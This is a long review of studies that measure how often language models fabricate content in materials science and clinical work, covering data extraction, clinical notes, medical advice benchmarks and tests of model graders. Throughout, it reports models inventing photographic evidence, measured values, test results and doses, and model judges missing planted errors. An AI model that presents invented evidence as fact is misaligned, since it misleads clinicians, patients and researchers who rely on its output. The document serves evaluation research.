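In *PolyReal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), polymer scientists collected photographs, spectra, data files and reaction diagrams from real research and wrote 545 questions about them. The questions cover basic knowledge, laboratory safety, reaction mechanisms, raw data and possible applications. For each question, the scientists divided the right answer into key scoring points, such as recognising that a large container of flammable solvent is standing on the bench.

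A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with these points. Recall is the share of the key points that an answer covers. Precision is:

precision = pieces of information that match a key point ÷ (matching pieces + unwanted pieces)

Four of the 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored as follows:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57% | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 76% | 58% |
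| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 78% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 32% | 37% |

o3 had the highest overall F1, which combines precision and recall. Its precision was 57%. The other 43% was unwanted pieces, which include irrelevant facts, repetition and filler as well as errors, so it isn't the rate of false statements. The published scores combine all the types, but the judge's instructions require it to label each unwanted piece by type, so the team could calculate a rate for false statements without grading anything again.

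Access to a search tool helped GPT-4o cover more of the key points on the more knowledge-based questions, raising its recall from 30% to 38%, but its precision fell from 58% to 56%.

All the models did much worse on laboratory safety, where the best F1 was o3's 41%. One photograph shows a cluttered bench with large containers of two solvents, ethyl acetate and DMF. o3 correctly warned that ethyl acetate is a fire hazard, but it described several open or loosely capped containers where the photograph shows one closed container. It also listed a "possible heating mantle", a device for warming flasks, among the ignition sources and mentioned a relief valve, but neither was in the photograph.

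Liu and colleagues call this pattern "Correct Conclusion, Fabricated Evidence". They suggest that the model added the mantle by association, because chemical reactors and heating mantles often appear together in safety texts. That is plausible, but a single answer can't establish it. The team could test it by photographing the same bench with and without the reactor and checking whether the model mentions the mantle only when the reactor is present. The mantle is also a weaker example than the open containers, because o3 called the mantle "possible" but stated the containers as fact.

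A reader of this answer might waste time looking for a heating mantle and overlook a real hazard. But o3 would still get the key point for identifying the solvent, and the invented container would lower its score no more than an empty phrase such as "in conclusion" would.

The same thing happened when the models had to work out a structure from an NMR image, a written description of the infrared spectrum and the molecular formula. In its reasoning, o3 cited a methyl signal split into three peaks, but the image contained no such signal. The team thinks the model chose a structure that fitted the formula and then described the evidence that structure would produce. Repeating the question without the formula would show how much the formula contributed.

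Models can also score well on some of the questions without seeing the images. When Liu and colleagues removed the images from three of the five question types, o3's F1 fell only from 60% to 56%. The model kept most of its score, although they take the drop as proof that the images are essential. To catch invented visual evidence, an evaluator should therefore ask about details that only the image shows, such as how many containers are open.

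### When specialists grade the answers

Superconductivity in cuprates, a family of copper-based ceramics, is a hard test because after four decades physicists still disagree about why these materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) had 12 experts write 67 questions about cuprates. The team put the questions to six AI systems in December 2024. Nine of the experts then graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had written them, giving zero, one or two points each for balance, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence.

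Google's NotebookLM, which answered from 1,726 experimental papers that the team had selected, did best overall. All the systems did well on questions with a definite numerical answer, but worse when they had to connect experiments described in different terms. For one question, the experts expected ten lines of evidence, but even the best answers included only a few.

The experts also found that the systems sometimes presented speculation as accepted fact and gave citations that had nothing to do with cuprates. In one case, systems cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in some cuprates but left out later papers that revised it, even though the collection included them. Such an answer can mislead a student even if every paper it cites is real.

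The study doesn't provide a fabrication rate because its rubric has no separate score for invented content. A low mark for evidence could mean that a cited paper doesn't exist, that it is irrelevant, or that the answer cites too few papers. Recording the reason would have added little work for the experts, who are among the few people able to do this task. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the systems they tested are out of date.

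A later study, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026), tried to do without expert grading. It used language models to score how strongly each of about 18,000 papers supports nine explanations of superconductivity. To test reliability, the researchers rescored 50 random papers with reworded prompts, different settings and other models, and the scores stayed broadly the same.

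Stable scores can still be wrong, since several models may misread a paper in the same way. The test was also easier than it sounds. Only 5,446 of the papers, about 30%, received a score above zero, so perhaps 15 of the 50 contained anything to disagree about. Including papers with no relevant claim helps catch invented opinions, but Cheng and colleagues would need to report the results for those papers separately.

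### Recipes for solids

Chemists often make ceramics by mixing powders and firing them, so a recipe mainly lists the starting powders, temperatures and times. An invented temperature can be hard to detect from the finished product. For example, a model might generate a recipe that hardens anatase, a crystal form of titanium dioxide, by firing it at 1,000 °C. Most of the product would probably be rutile, another form of the same compound. A chemical analysis would miss the change because the composition is the same, but X-ray diffraction would detect it because it shows how the atoms are arranged.

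Few tests cover such recipes. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* (2025) cites a score of 3.7 out of 5 for GPT-4o on recipes for atomic layer deposition, a method of coating surfaces one very thin layer at a time. The score measures overall quality, so an otherwise good answer could do well despite containing an invented temperature.

*What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) describes a test based on 240 laboratory syntheses, in which a language model picks the better of two recipes for the same material. Because the answers come from experiments, the test avoids the bias towards published successes. But the model only chooses between recipes it is given, so it has no chance to make one up. To measure fabrication, an evaluator would have to ask for a recipe and its source, then check whether the source contains the recipe.

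### Values that are not in the paper

The best evidence in materials science comes from data extraction, in which a model reads papers and enters the values it finds into a database. An evaluator can check each value against the text.

Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. They gave it 100 sentences that contained 179 values between them, and 1,912 sentences that contained numbers but no bulk modulus. They ran the test with and without follow-up questions (the counts come from their percentages):

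| | Without follow-up questions | With follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values extracted | 177 of 179 | 157 of 179 |
| False values extracted | About 240 | About 16 |
| Precision | 42.7% | 90.8% |

Nearly all the false values came from passages that didn't contain a bulk modulus, so an evaluator who tests only passages known to contain data will miss most of them. Some may have been real numbers for a similar property, such as Young's modulus, which has the same units. Precision also depends on the mix of sentences. If the test had contained equal numbers of sentences with and without data, the same tendency to invent values would have given a precision of about 93% even without follow-up questions.

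After the model has put the values in a table, the software asks follow-up questions about whether each value is in the text and whether it belongs to the material listed. Each question suggests that the table may contain a mistake, repeats the passage and requires a yes or no. If the model answers no, the software discards the data. The instructions also allow the model to say that a value is missing, which removes some of the pressure to supply one. The process lost about 20 correct values, which is worthwhile for a database that people will use to choose materials.

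Asking the model where it found each value also helps. Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract data on 396 alloys from 100 papers. When the model extracted everything in one pass, it missed 37 alloys and added 12 that the papers' authors had never made. The added alloys came from discussions of other people's work or of hypothetical cases, which the model recorded as the authors' own experiments. When it worked in stages and gave a basis in the text for every value, it missed 13 alloys and added none.

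Newer models seem to invent less, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) describes a "marked absence of hallucinations" in data that Gemini 3 Pro extracted from 30 articles. The team checked the data against 11,967 reference values. The quoted phrase meant that the model made up no experiments and gave no physically implausible values. A plausible invented value could be missed under this definition, especially in data from graphs, where the model made most of its errors and a misread point looks the same as an invented one.

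In *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026), a manual check of 120 extracted records found the right value in 113, but only 101 were correct in every respect. The errors included missing units and ranges reduced to single numbers. Polak and Morgan saw similar errors with cooling rates, where the model kept the digits from the paper but changed an upper limit, "<0.1", into a measurement, "0.1".

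Gemini 3.1 Pro still had trouble extracting complete experiments. On Chong and Colindres's alloy papers, it scored an F1 of 95% when extracting only hardness values, but 71% for measurements when it also had to record each alloy's internal structure and how it was made. These scores don't distinguish values the model invented from real values it put in the wrong place.

A careless definition of fabrication can also miss invented values. In *MeasHalu*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a penalty for fabrication, but the penalty applies only when the extracted text isn't a valid quantity. An invented "450 MPa" is a valid quantity, so it would escape this penalty, although another part of the training penalises answers that don't match the reference.

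Wang and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown of errors. Of 40 errors in material properties, 25 were confusions, mostly values assigned to the wrong alloy, ten were omissions, and five were values the model had calculated when it shouldn't have. For example, one paper gave an alloy's base strength as 165 megapascals and the contribution of tiny particles as 244.3. The model added them and recorded 409 as the measured strength, though nobody had measured it. The team suggests discarding any value that the model marks as inferred, but that won't catch a sum recorded as a measurement.

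## Counting fabrication in clinical notes and medical advice

When a language model writes up a consultation, it turns a long source into a short record that other people later treat as fact, much as it does when extracting data on alloys. Doctors and patients also commonly ask language models questions, which the models answer from their training or from documents they find.

Clinical notes and medical advice need different reference standards. For a note, the standard is the consultation. If a patient says she takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril and the note records 20, the note is wrong, even if 20 would suit her better. If she mistakenly says that lisinopril is a painkiller, the note is accurate if it records that she believes this. A model that told her lisinopril is a painkiller would be giving wrong advice, because the standard for advice is the medical evidence.

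### Labelling notes sentence by sentence

The most detailed count of errors in notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly mock appointments in primary care. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the notes, and the team varied the prompts and the steps it followed. Fifty doctors took part in the checking, which worked like this:

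1. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript. If nothing in the transcript supported the sentence, they labelled it a hallucination.
2. They then went through the transcript. If a sentence was clinically relevant but missing from the note, they labelled it an omission.
3. They rated an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and otherwise as minor.
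4. A senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

The results were as follows (the last row comes from dividing by the 450 notes):

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

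Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to harm patients. This is true for a single error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The 3.45% omission rate also makes omissions look rarer than they were, because its denominator includes every sentence in the transcript, and many of those are greetings or small talk that don't belong in a note.

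The team classed only 82 of the 191 hallucinations as fabrications, meaning information with no basis in the transcript. These fabrications made up 0.63% of the sentences in the notes. Another 56 hallucinations were negations, in which the model negated something clinically relevant. In the other 53, the model mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had stated.

The team considers negations the most worrying type, because a reader without the transcript can't tell which version is true. MDedge quotes Wael Salloum of Mendel, a clinical AI company, who has seen summaries that list "no known drug allergies" for patients who have them. A doctor who read that might prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to.

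### How the workflow changed the error rate

The 1.47% is an average over very different experiments, so it doesn't describe any one system. In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of all those counted, while a similar experiment without the extra step produced nine. The average also seems to include 25 notes written by clinicians and an experiment in repairing deliberately flawed notes.

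Listing the facts first made the notes worse, which is surprising because extracting alloy data in stages had removed invented alloys. One possible reason is that the model no longer had access to the transcript when it wrote the note, so any mistake in the list carried over into the note. In the alloy study, by contrast, the model had to give a basis in the paper for every value.

Better prompts helped. In one comparison, the new prompt told the model to include important negative findings and to mark the status of a problem as "unknown" if nobody had mentioned it. Major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. In another series of experiments, major omissions fell from 61 to zero.

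However, the team compared its prompts on the same consultations it used to improve them, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. It found no major omissions in 25 notes, but with so few notes, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product.

### Why published rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%

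*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucination rates in studies of medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, and that 44% of hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or management. The 1.47% and the 44% both match the results of Asgari and colleagues, so a reader could easily mistake results from one company's experiments with GPT-4 for findings about the whole field.

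Much of the range can come from whether a study counts sentences or whole notes. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' experiments averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of notes that long would contain at least one. For 100-sentence summaries, the figure would be 77%. This may help explain why Mendel found in 2024, as MDedge reports, that almost every GPT-4o or Llama 3 summary of a medical record contained at least one hallucination.

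Counts of fabrication also depend on how it is defined. The dispute over inference showed that a strict judge and a lenient one can differ almost fourfold on the same notes. Even two strict graders might disagree about an example from Kim and colleagues, in which the record says that a woman denied having edema (swelling caused by trapped fluid) and the summary says that she denied leg swelling. They count this as a hallucinated symptom because edema can occur anywhere in the body. But a patient with no edema anywhere has none in her legs, so the summary is narrower than the record without contradicting it.

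Some source documents are also harder to summarise than others. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% for summaries of reports on operations to remove blood clots after a stroke. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the blocked vessel, and another 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. The reports repeat "left" and "right" and use many short codes such as M1 and A1, so a model can easily combine them wrongly. Many of the errors were therefore probably real terms in the wrong place, but others were inventions, such as an artery that appeared nowhere in the report's findings.

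Some studies measure advice as well as summaries. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, also about stroke, reports an average hallucination rate of 33.6% for models working alone and 20.6% for a system of several agents working together. Omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. Ranking these systems against a note-taking product with a rate of 1.47% would make little sense, because a recommendation cannot be checked against a transcript alone.

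Much less evidence comes from working clinics. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a scoping review of 30 studies by Bednarczyk (2025), in which only two studies tested a system on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risks to patients. They also mention that outpatient doctors have been sceptical about whether DAX Copilot, a commercial note-taking program, saves time, but this doesn't measure how often it invents things. A clinic could measure that by recording a random sample of consultations and checking both the draft notes and the versions the doctors signed against the recordings. The difference would show how many errors the doctors caught.

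### How often people add things too

A model's error rate is easier to interpret beside a human one. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide such a comparison for summaries of cancer research. An automated check flagged 40.6% of the facts in lay summaries written by people and 9.6% of those in scientific summaries written by models.

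Five language models split each summary into single facts and compared each fact with the title and abstract of the original paper. A fact counted as a hallucination if at least three of the five models found no support for it.

The two sets of summaries differ in ways that make the human writers look worse:

- **Purpose:** A lay summary has to explain things. If a writer adds that the prostate is a gland below the bladder, the statement is true and useful, but it counts as a hallucination if the abstract doesn't contain it. Stenzl and colleagues think added context of this kind explains much of the gap.
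- **Source:** People who write lay summaries can draw on the whole paper. A correct detail from the methods section would fail a check against the abstract.
- **Papers:** The human summaries covered a mixture of cancer papers from the journal eLife and the publisher PLOS, while the models summarised papers about prostate cancer.
- **Judges:** All five of the models that checked the facts had also written some of the summaries.

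The 40.6% therefore measures how much the writers added to the abstract, and it doesn't mean that experts invent two-fifths of what they write. The ten summarising models, which date from around 2024, also wrote lay summaries. Comparing those with the human summaries would have been fairer, especially if both had covered the same papers.

The study also gives the human summaries a faithfulness score of 61.6%, where higher is better. The highest hallucination rate in the published range happens to be 61.6% too, so the score could be mistaken for a hallucination rate.

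Asgari and colleagues also asked clinicians to write notes from the same transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's, but fewer omissions. The researchers also say that their best experiments had fewer errors than human notes in an earlier study, which averaged one error and four omissions per note. One of these experiments had ten major and 74 minor omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which isn't far below four. The other had 2.2 per note, a clearer improvement, although the earlier study may have counted omissions differently.

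Reviewers rated doctors' notes higher than a model's in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*. These notes pass responsibility for a patient from the emergency department to another team. On a scale of one to five, the doctors' notes averaged 4.90 for correctness and 4.50 for patient safety, and the model's averaged 4.52 and 4.06. For correctness, the doctors' notes got a five in 91% of ratings, compared with 65% for the model's. This is a much fairer comparison than the one between lay and scientific summaries because both kinds of note had the same purpose. But we can't tell from a rating of four whether the model made something up or chose an imprecise word.

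### Whether medical training helps

Many studies of medical advice don't measure fabrication. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviews 11 studies on dementia care, only two of which measured it. In one, GPT-4 invented three scores on a common memory and thinking test, while the older LLaMA-2 invented 27. The other found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers, though a true rate of about 5% could still produce that result.

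Kim and colleagues compared 11 models on seven tasks. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for models with special medical training. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge.

These percentages don't describe everyday medical advice. Kim and colleagues used Med-HALT, the 2023 benchmark whose tasks include fake questions. The benchmark resembles an exam more than a conversation with a patient. They also had models put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians highlighted each hallucination in the answers, classified it and rated its risk. One model listed an irregular pulse among the emergency department's findings, though the report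 didn't list it there.

It can be hard to tell whether an error comes from reasoning or knowledge, or whether it is an error at all. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a man had a rash and a high level of globulins, a group of blood proteins that includes antibodies. The model's answer was that this indicated increased antibody production. Kim and colleagues call that a misinterpretation because the real explanation was that HIV had activated the man's B cells. But B cells make antibodies, so the model's answer was probably correct, though incomplete. One physician might record an omission and another a failure to reason about causes.

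The gap between 76.6% and 51.3% is also weak evidence that medical training makes models worse. An early version of the study included medical models from 2023, such as Meditron and Med-Alpaca, alongside much newer general ones, such as o3-mini. A medical model can be better than the general model its developers started from and still score lower than a newer or larger one.

An evaluator should compare a medical model with the model it was trained from to find out what the medical training did. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for this comparison, although its main aim was to find where errors begin. The team gave 11 models 7,031 questions about medical images. The models had to describe each image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, reason from both and then answer. The team gave the model a correct description of the image to test recall separately, and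 supplied both the description and the knowledge to test reasoning.

Lingshu-7B is a medical model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so these two are the most useful pair:

| Model | Correct answers | Errors in seeing | Errors in recall | Errors in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 52.7% | 52.2% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (newer general) | 64.3% | 52.0% | 30.5% | 5.1% |
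| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

Medical training seems to have helped a lot, especially with recall. But Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller and newer general model, gave more correct answers than Lingshu, with slightly more recall errors and far fewer reasoning errors. This fits the physicians' view that reasoning is a weak point of medical models, although here every model's most common errors were in visual perception. A model from the Qwen3.5 family wrote the reference descriptions and another judged the answers, which may have favoured Qwen3.5-4B.

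A specialised model can also be the best choice for a narrow task. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small medical model MedGemma 1.5 averaged 43.9 out of 100 on text tasks, while the large general models scored between 66 and 69. Yet MedGemma scored 82.5 on choosing the right hospital department for a patient, ahead of the best general model in the comparison, Grok 4.20, which scored 73.5. A hospital shouldn't assume that a medical model invents less, but it shouldn't rule one out without trying it on the task in question.

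### What HealthBench rewards

Advice in ordinary language needs a different kind of scoring, since two good answers may have few sentences in common. The best-known attempt is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians helped to write criteria for the model's final reply in each one. Each criterion adds up to ten points for something a good reply should do or subtracts up to ten for something it shouldn't. A model judge decides which criteria a reply meets. The score is then:

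score = points earned ÷ total of all positive points

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the physicians have written four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care if the child has a stiff neck | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the dose of medicine depends on weight | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how old the child is | +4 | Yes | No |
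| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −7 | No | No |
| Score | | 100% | 76% |

If Reply A also supported its advice with a trial that nobody ran, it would still score 100%, because none of the criteria mentions trials. Reply B contains no fabrication but scores 24 points lower because it leaves out a question. If Reply A recommended aspirin as well as citing the invented trial, it would still score 59%.

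Like the coverage scores for laboratory hazards, the score is therefore better at detecting omissions than fabrications, which it catches only if a criterion happens to cover them. In OpenAI's original results, its o3 model scored 60%. That doesn't mean that 40% of what it wrote was false, because a model can lose those points by leaving things out. Evaluators who want a fabrication rate could use the same conversations but check every factual claim in the replies, including those that no criterion mentions. (Whether judges with rubrics notice planted errors comes up in the discussion of graders.)

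### Following an invented value through a consultation

Doctors often form a first impression before test results arrive. If a model makes up a result at this stage, it may discard it when the real one arrives or build a diagnosis on it. Evaluators who score only the final answer can't tell where the mistake began.

Ding and colleagues designed part of MedBench v5 to trace this. They started with 90 cases and made eight versions of each, for a total of 720. One version gives the model being tested all the information in order. The others leave out important evidence, add a contradiction, delay some of the results, or combine these changes. A model judge splits each reply into claims and checks them against the facts the tested model had received by that point.

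Suppose a woman has stomach pain and her blood results aren't back yet, but the model writes that her haemoglobin is low, at 9 grams per decilitre. In its next reply it repeats the number and concludes from it that she must be bleeding from an ulcer. The real result comes back normal, but the final diagnosis still lists anaemia as evidence. Each of these steps counts towards a different measure of fabrication.

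The table shows the eight measures and the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 50 text cases, first with complete information and then with some evidence missing and some delayed:

| Measure | Complete information | Missing and delayed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers that are invented | 7% | 10% |
| Share of factual claims without support | 10% | 12% |
| Share of inventions that reappear in later replies | 12% | 23% |
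| How often an invention becomes a premise for later reasoning, out of all opportunities | 8% | 17% |
| Share of the final evidence that is invented or unsupported | 4% | 8% |
| How often the model leaves out critical real evidence, out of all opportunities | 3% | 6% |
| Share of inventions the model corrects after a contradiction exposes them | 100% | 57% |
| New inventions per contradiction | 0% | 21% |

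The model invented only slightly more when evidence was missing and late, but it was about twice as likely to repeat an invention or reason from it. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models and conclude that the main danger is that inventions persist. On the 15 cases with images, GPT-5.5's share of inventions that reappeared rose from 5% to 33%. Its share of invented numbers also rose, from zero to 8%, so persistence wasn't the only problem.

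Part of the increase may come from the design. If cases with delayed results have more turns, an invented detail has more chances to reappear. A fairer comparison would use the same number of turns in every version, with a harmless message in place of the late result.

Some of the percentages are also based on very few events. The team averages only over cases in which the relevant event occurred, such as a contradiction that exposed an invention. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly noticed none of the contradictions in the text cases, while the two other models noticed all of them. The team had added no contradictions to those versions, so each of these results may come from a single case. The 100% in the table could also be based on very few events.

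The team compared automatic scores with human ratings for 440 answers from the main benchmark. Agreement was only fair, and the comparison didn't cover the eight measures. For now, those measures are more useful as a list of what to look for than as precise rates.

### Checking doses

Doses are an obvious thing to check with this method, because a model can invent one early in a conversation and repeat it in the final prescription. MedBench v5 counts invented doses among its invented numbers but doesn't report them separately.

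The benchmark has a separate task in which models check whether prescriptions are reasonable, safe and compliant with the rules. Nine large general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 37 and 41 out of 100. The same models scored between 74 and 79 on another task, explaining medicines to patients. The two tasks use different mixtures of questions and scoring, so the gap may not be as large as it looks. Still, a good explanation of a drug isn't reliable evidence that the model would notice a bad prescription for it.

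A low score on that task doesn't measure how often a model invents a dose. To measure that, pharmacists would have to grade each part of an answer separately. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, and the model replies that a child of 20 kilograms needs 300 milligrams. The model has applied the usual rule of 15 milligrams per kilogram correctly, but the parent never mentioned the child's weight. If the child weighs 10 kilograms, that dose is double the correct one. A pharmacist who checked only the rule and the arithmetic would pass the answer, so the grading form should also include a question about where each patient detail came from.

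One of Asgari and colleagues' templates for clinical notes asks for the name, dose, frequency and purpose of every medicine, but patients often remember only that they take "a small white tablet". The software may then invent a dose to fill the blank, just as a model may invent a value for an empty field on a safety data sheet. A test of note-taking software should therefore include consultations in which nobody states the dose, and count how often the software writes one down anyway.

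## Testing the graders: experts, rubrics and model judges

If a grader misses half of the invented doses in a model's answers, the reported fabrication rate will be about half the true rate. If the grader also marks correct doses as invented, the reported rate may be too high. Two hospitals could therefore give the same answers to different graders and publish different fabrication rates.

Expert chemists and a model judge disagreed about ChemCrow, an agent that connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) gave ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 the same tasks, such as planning a synthesis or explaining a reaction mechanism. Expert chemists scored the answers, and so did GPT-4, prompted to mark them as a teacher would. The chemists preferred ChemCrow, giving it 9.24 out of 10 for accuracy and GPT-4 4.79, according to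 *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*. The model judge rated plain GPT-4 higher, usually because its answers were more fluent and looked more complete. The chemists rated GPT-4 above ChemCrow only on easy tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could rely on memory.

Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The chemists scored the correctness of the chemistry, the reasoning, and how fully each answer completed the task. Bran and colleagues told the judge to consider only whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thinking was right. But they pointed out that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer, and concluded that GPT-4 was unusable as a judge where factual accuracy matters.

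Judges have improved since 2023, but evaluators still choose them partly on price. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 30 medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. They replaced HealthBench's standard grader, GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive, so their HealthBench scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. On most of the other open-ended tests, they used two judges from different companies to limit the bias of either one. They also noticed that some new judges can correct a poor reference answer. This helps when the judge is right, but the judge is then no longer following the published answer key.

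### Planting one error at a time

Error injection tests a grader by adding one known error to an answer, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the grade falls. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, University of Oxford, September 2026) applied this test to three medical benchmarks that use rubrics: HealthBench; HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own questions; and LiveMedBench, which draws on online medical cases.

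The study planted 13 types of error. They were fabricated evidence, wrong doses, wrong thresholds (such as a blood pressure target), wrong treatments, missed contraindications, wrong diagnoses, unsupported extra diagnoses, too little urgency, too much urgency, omissions, failures to ask for information, overconfidence and overgeneralisation. Only some of these are fabrications, but a grader has to notice all of them. The team worked as follows:

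1. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions.
2. Two models decided which types of error would fit each answer. A wrong dose, for instance, needs an answer that mentions a medicine.
3. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, planted one error without seeing the rubric.
4. Software checked that the rest of the answer was nearly unchanged. A model judge then checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's care and read naturally.
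5. The benchmark's usual grader scored the original and altered answers separately against the same rubric.

Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then checked 117 pairs of answers to HealthBench questions, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer said the planted error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

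The graders were unanimous about wrong doses and thresholds, but they agreed on only two of the nine pairs involving fabricated evidence. In one of the nine, an answer about hair transplants supported a correct survival figure with an invented analysis of 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent. Neither disputed that the analysis was invented. A grading form should therefore have separate questions for whether something is fabricated and whether it matters.

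### What happened to the scores

For each pair, a win means that the original answer scored higher, and a loss means that the altered one did. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as a paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ number of pairs

If 100 pairs produce 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses, the result is (30 + 30) ÷ 100 = 0.60. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.5. The real results for HealthBench were very close to this example:

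| Benchmark | Pairs | Wins | Ties | Losses | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie, so the error usually made no difference to the score. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, even though its grader, GPT-5.4, is newer than GPT-4.1, which graded the other two. HealthBench Professional averages 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, so its rubrics have fewer chances to cover the altered fact.

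The losses are odd, because planting an error shouldn't improve an answer. Some may come from the rubrics themselves. For example, a rubric that awards points for recommending urgent care will reward an answer that sends someone with a mild headache to hospital. Other losses probably come from inconsistent grading. When the team had the same model regrade the HealthBench answers on another day, 13% of the pairs changed category. If inconsistency produced all the losses and an equal number of accidental wins, the rubrics detected only about 20% of the planted errors.

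A paired AUROC doesn't distinguish 100 ties from 50 wins and 50 losses, because both give 0.5. Evaluators should publish the number of wins, losses and ties.

Using a different model as the grader helped a little. On a second set of HealthBench pairs, paired AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties were still the most common result for each model, and all three graders agreed on only 37.7% of the pairs.

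### Errors nobody foresaw

The rubrics caught some types of error far better than others. This table compares six error types on HealthBench. A panel of three models decided whether each question had a criterion relevant to the planted error.

| Planted error | Reviews saying it could change care | Questions with no relevant criterion | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 24% | 0.846 |
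| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 0.761 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 0.541 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 0.518 |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.516 |

Every reviewer considered the wrong doses and thresholds important, yet they were among the errors that the rubrics detected least reliably. A physician who writes a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that a good answer should recommend urgent care, but she can't include a criterion for the dose of every medicine an answer might mention. Fabricated evidence is even harder to anticipate, because a model could invent any number of studies. For the same reason, a chemist's rubric for the aspirin procedure would have no criterion about the invented stabiliser.

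Longer rubrics don't solve this, because they often break ties in favour of the wrong answer. HealthBench questions with 16 or more criteria had fewer ties than those with six or fewer, but the original answer won only 68% of the untied pairs, compared with 88% for the shorter rubrics. The extra criteria may have given the grader more opportunities to be inconsistent about unrelated points.

Farrow and colleagues consider missing criteria the main limit on what rubrics can detect. There are other limits, since 65% of the questions with a planted omission had a relevant criterion, but the paired AUROC for omissions was only 0.615. A relevant criterion can also miss an error. For example, if a criterion only requires the answer to give a dose of paracetamol, a dangerous dose meets it.

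### Asking for the error by name

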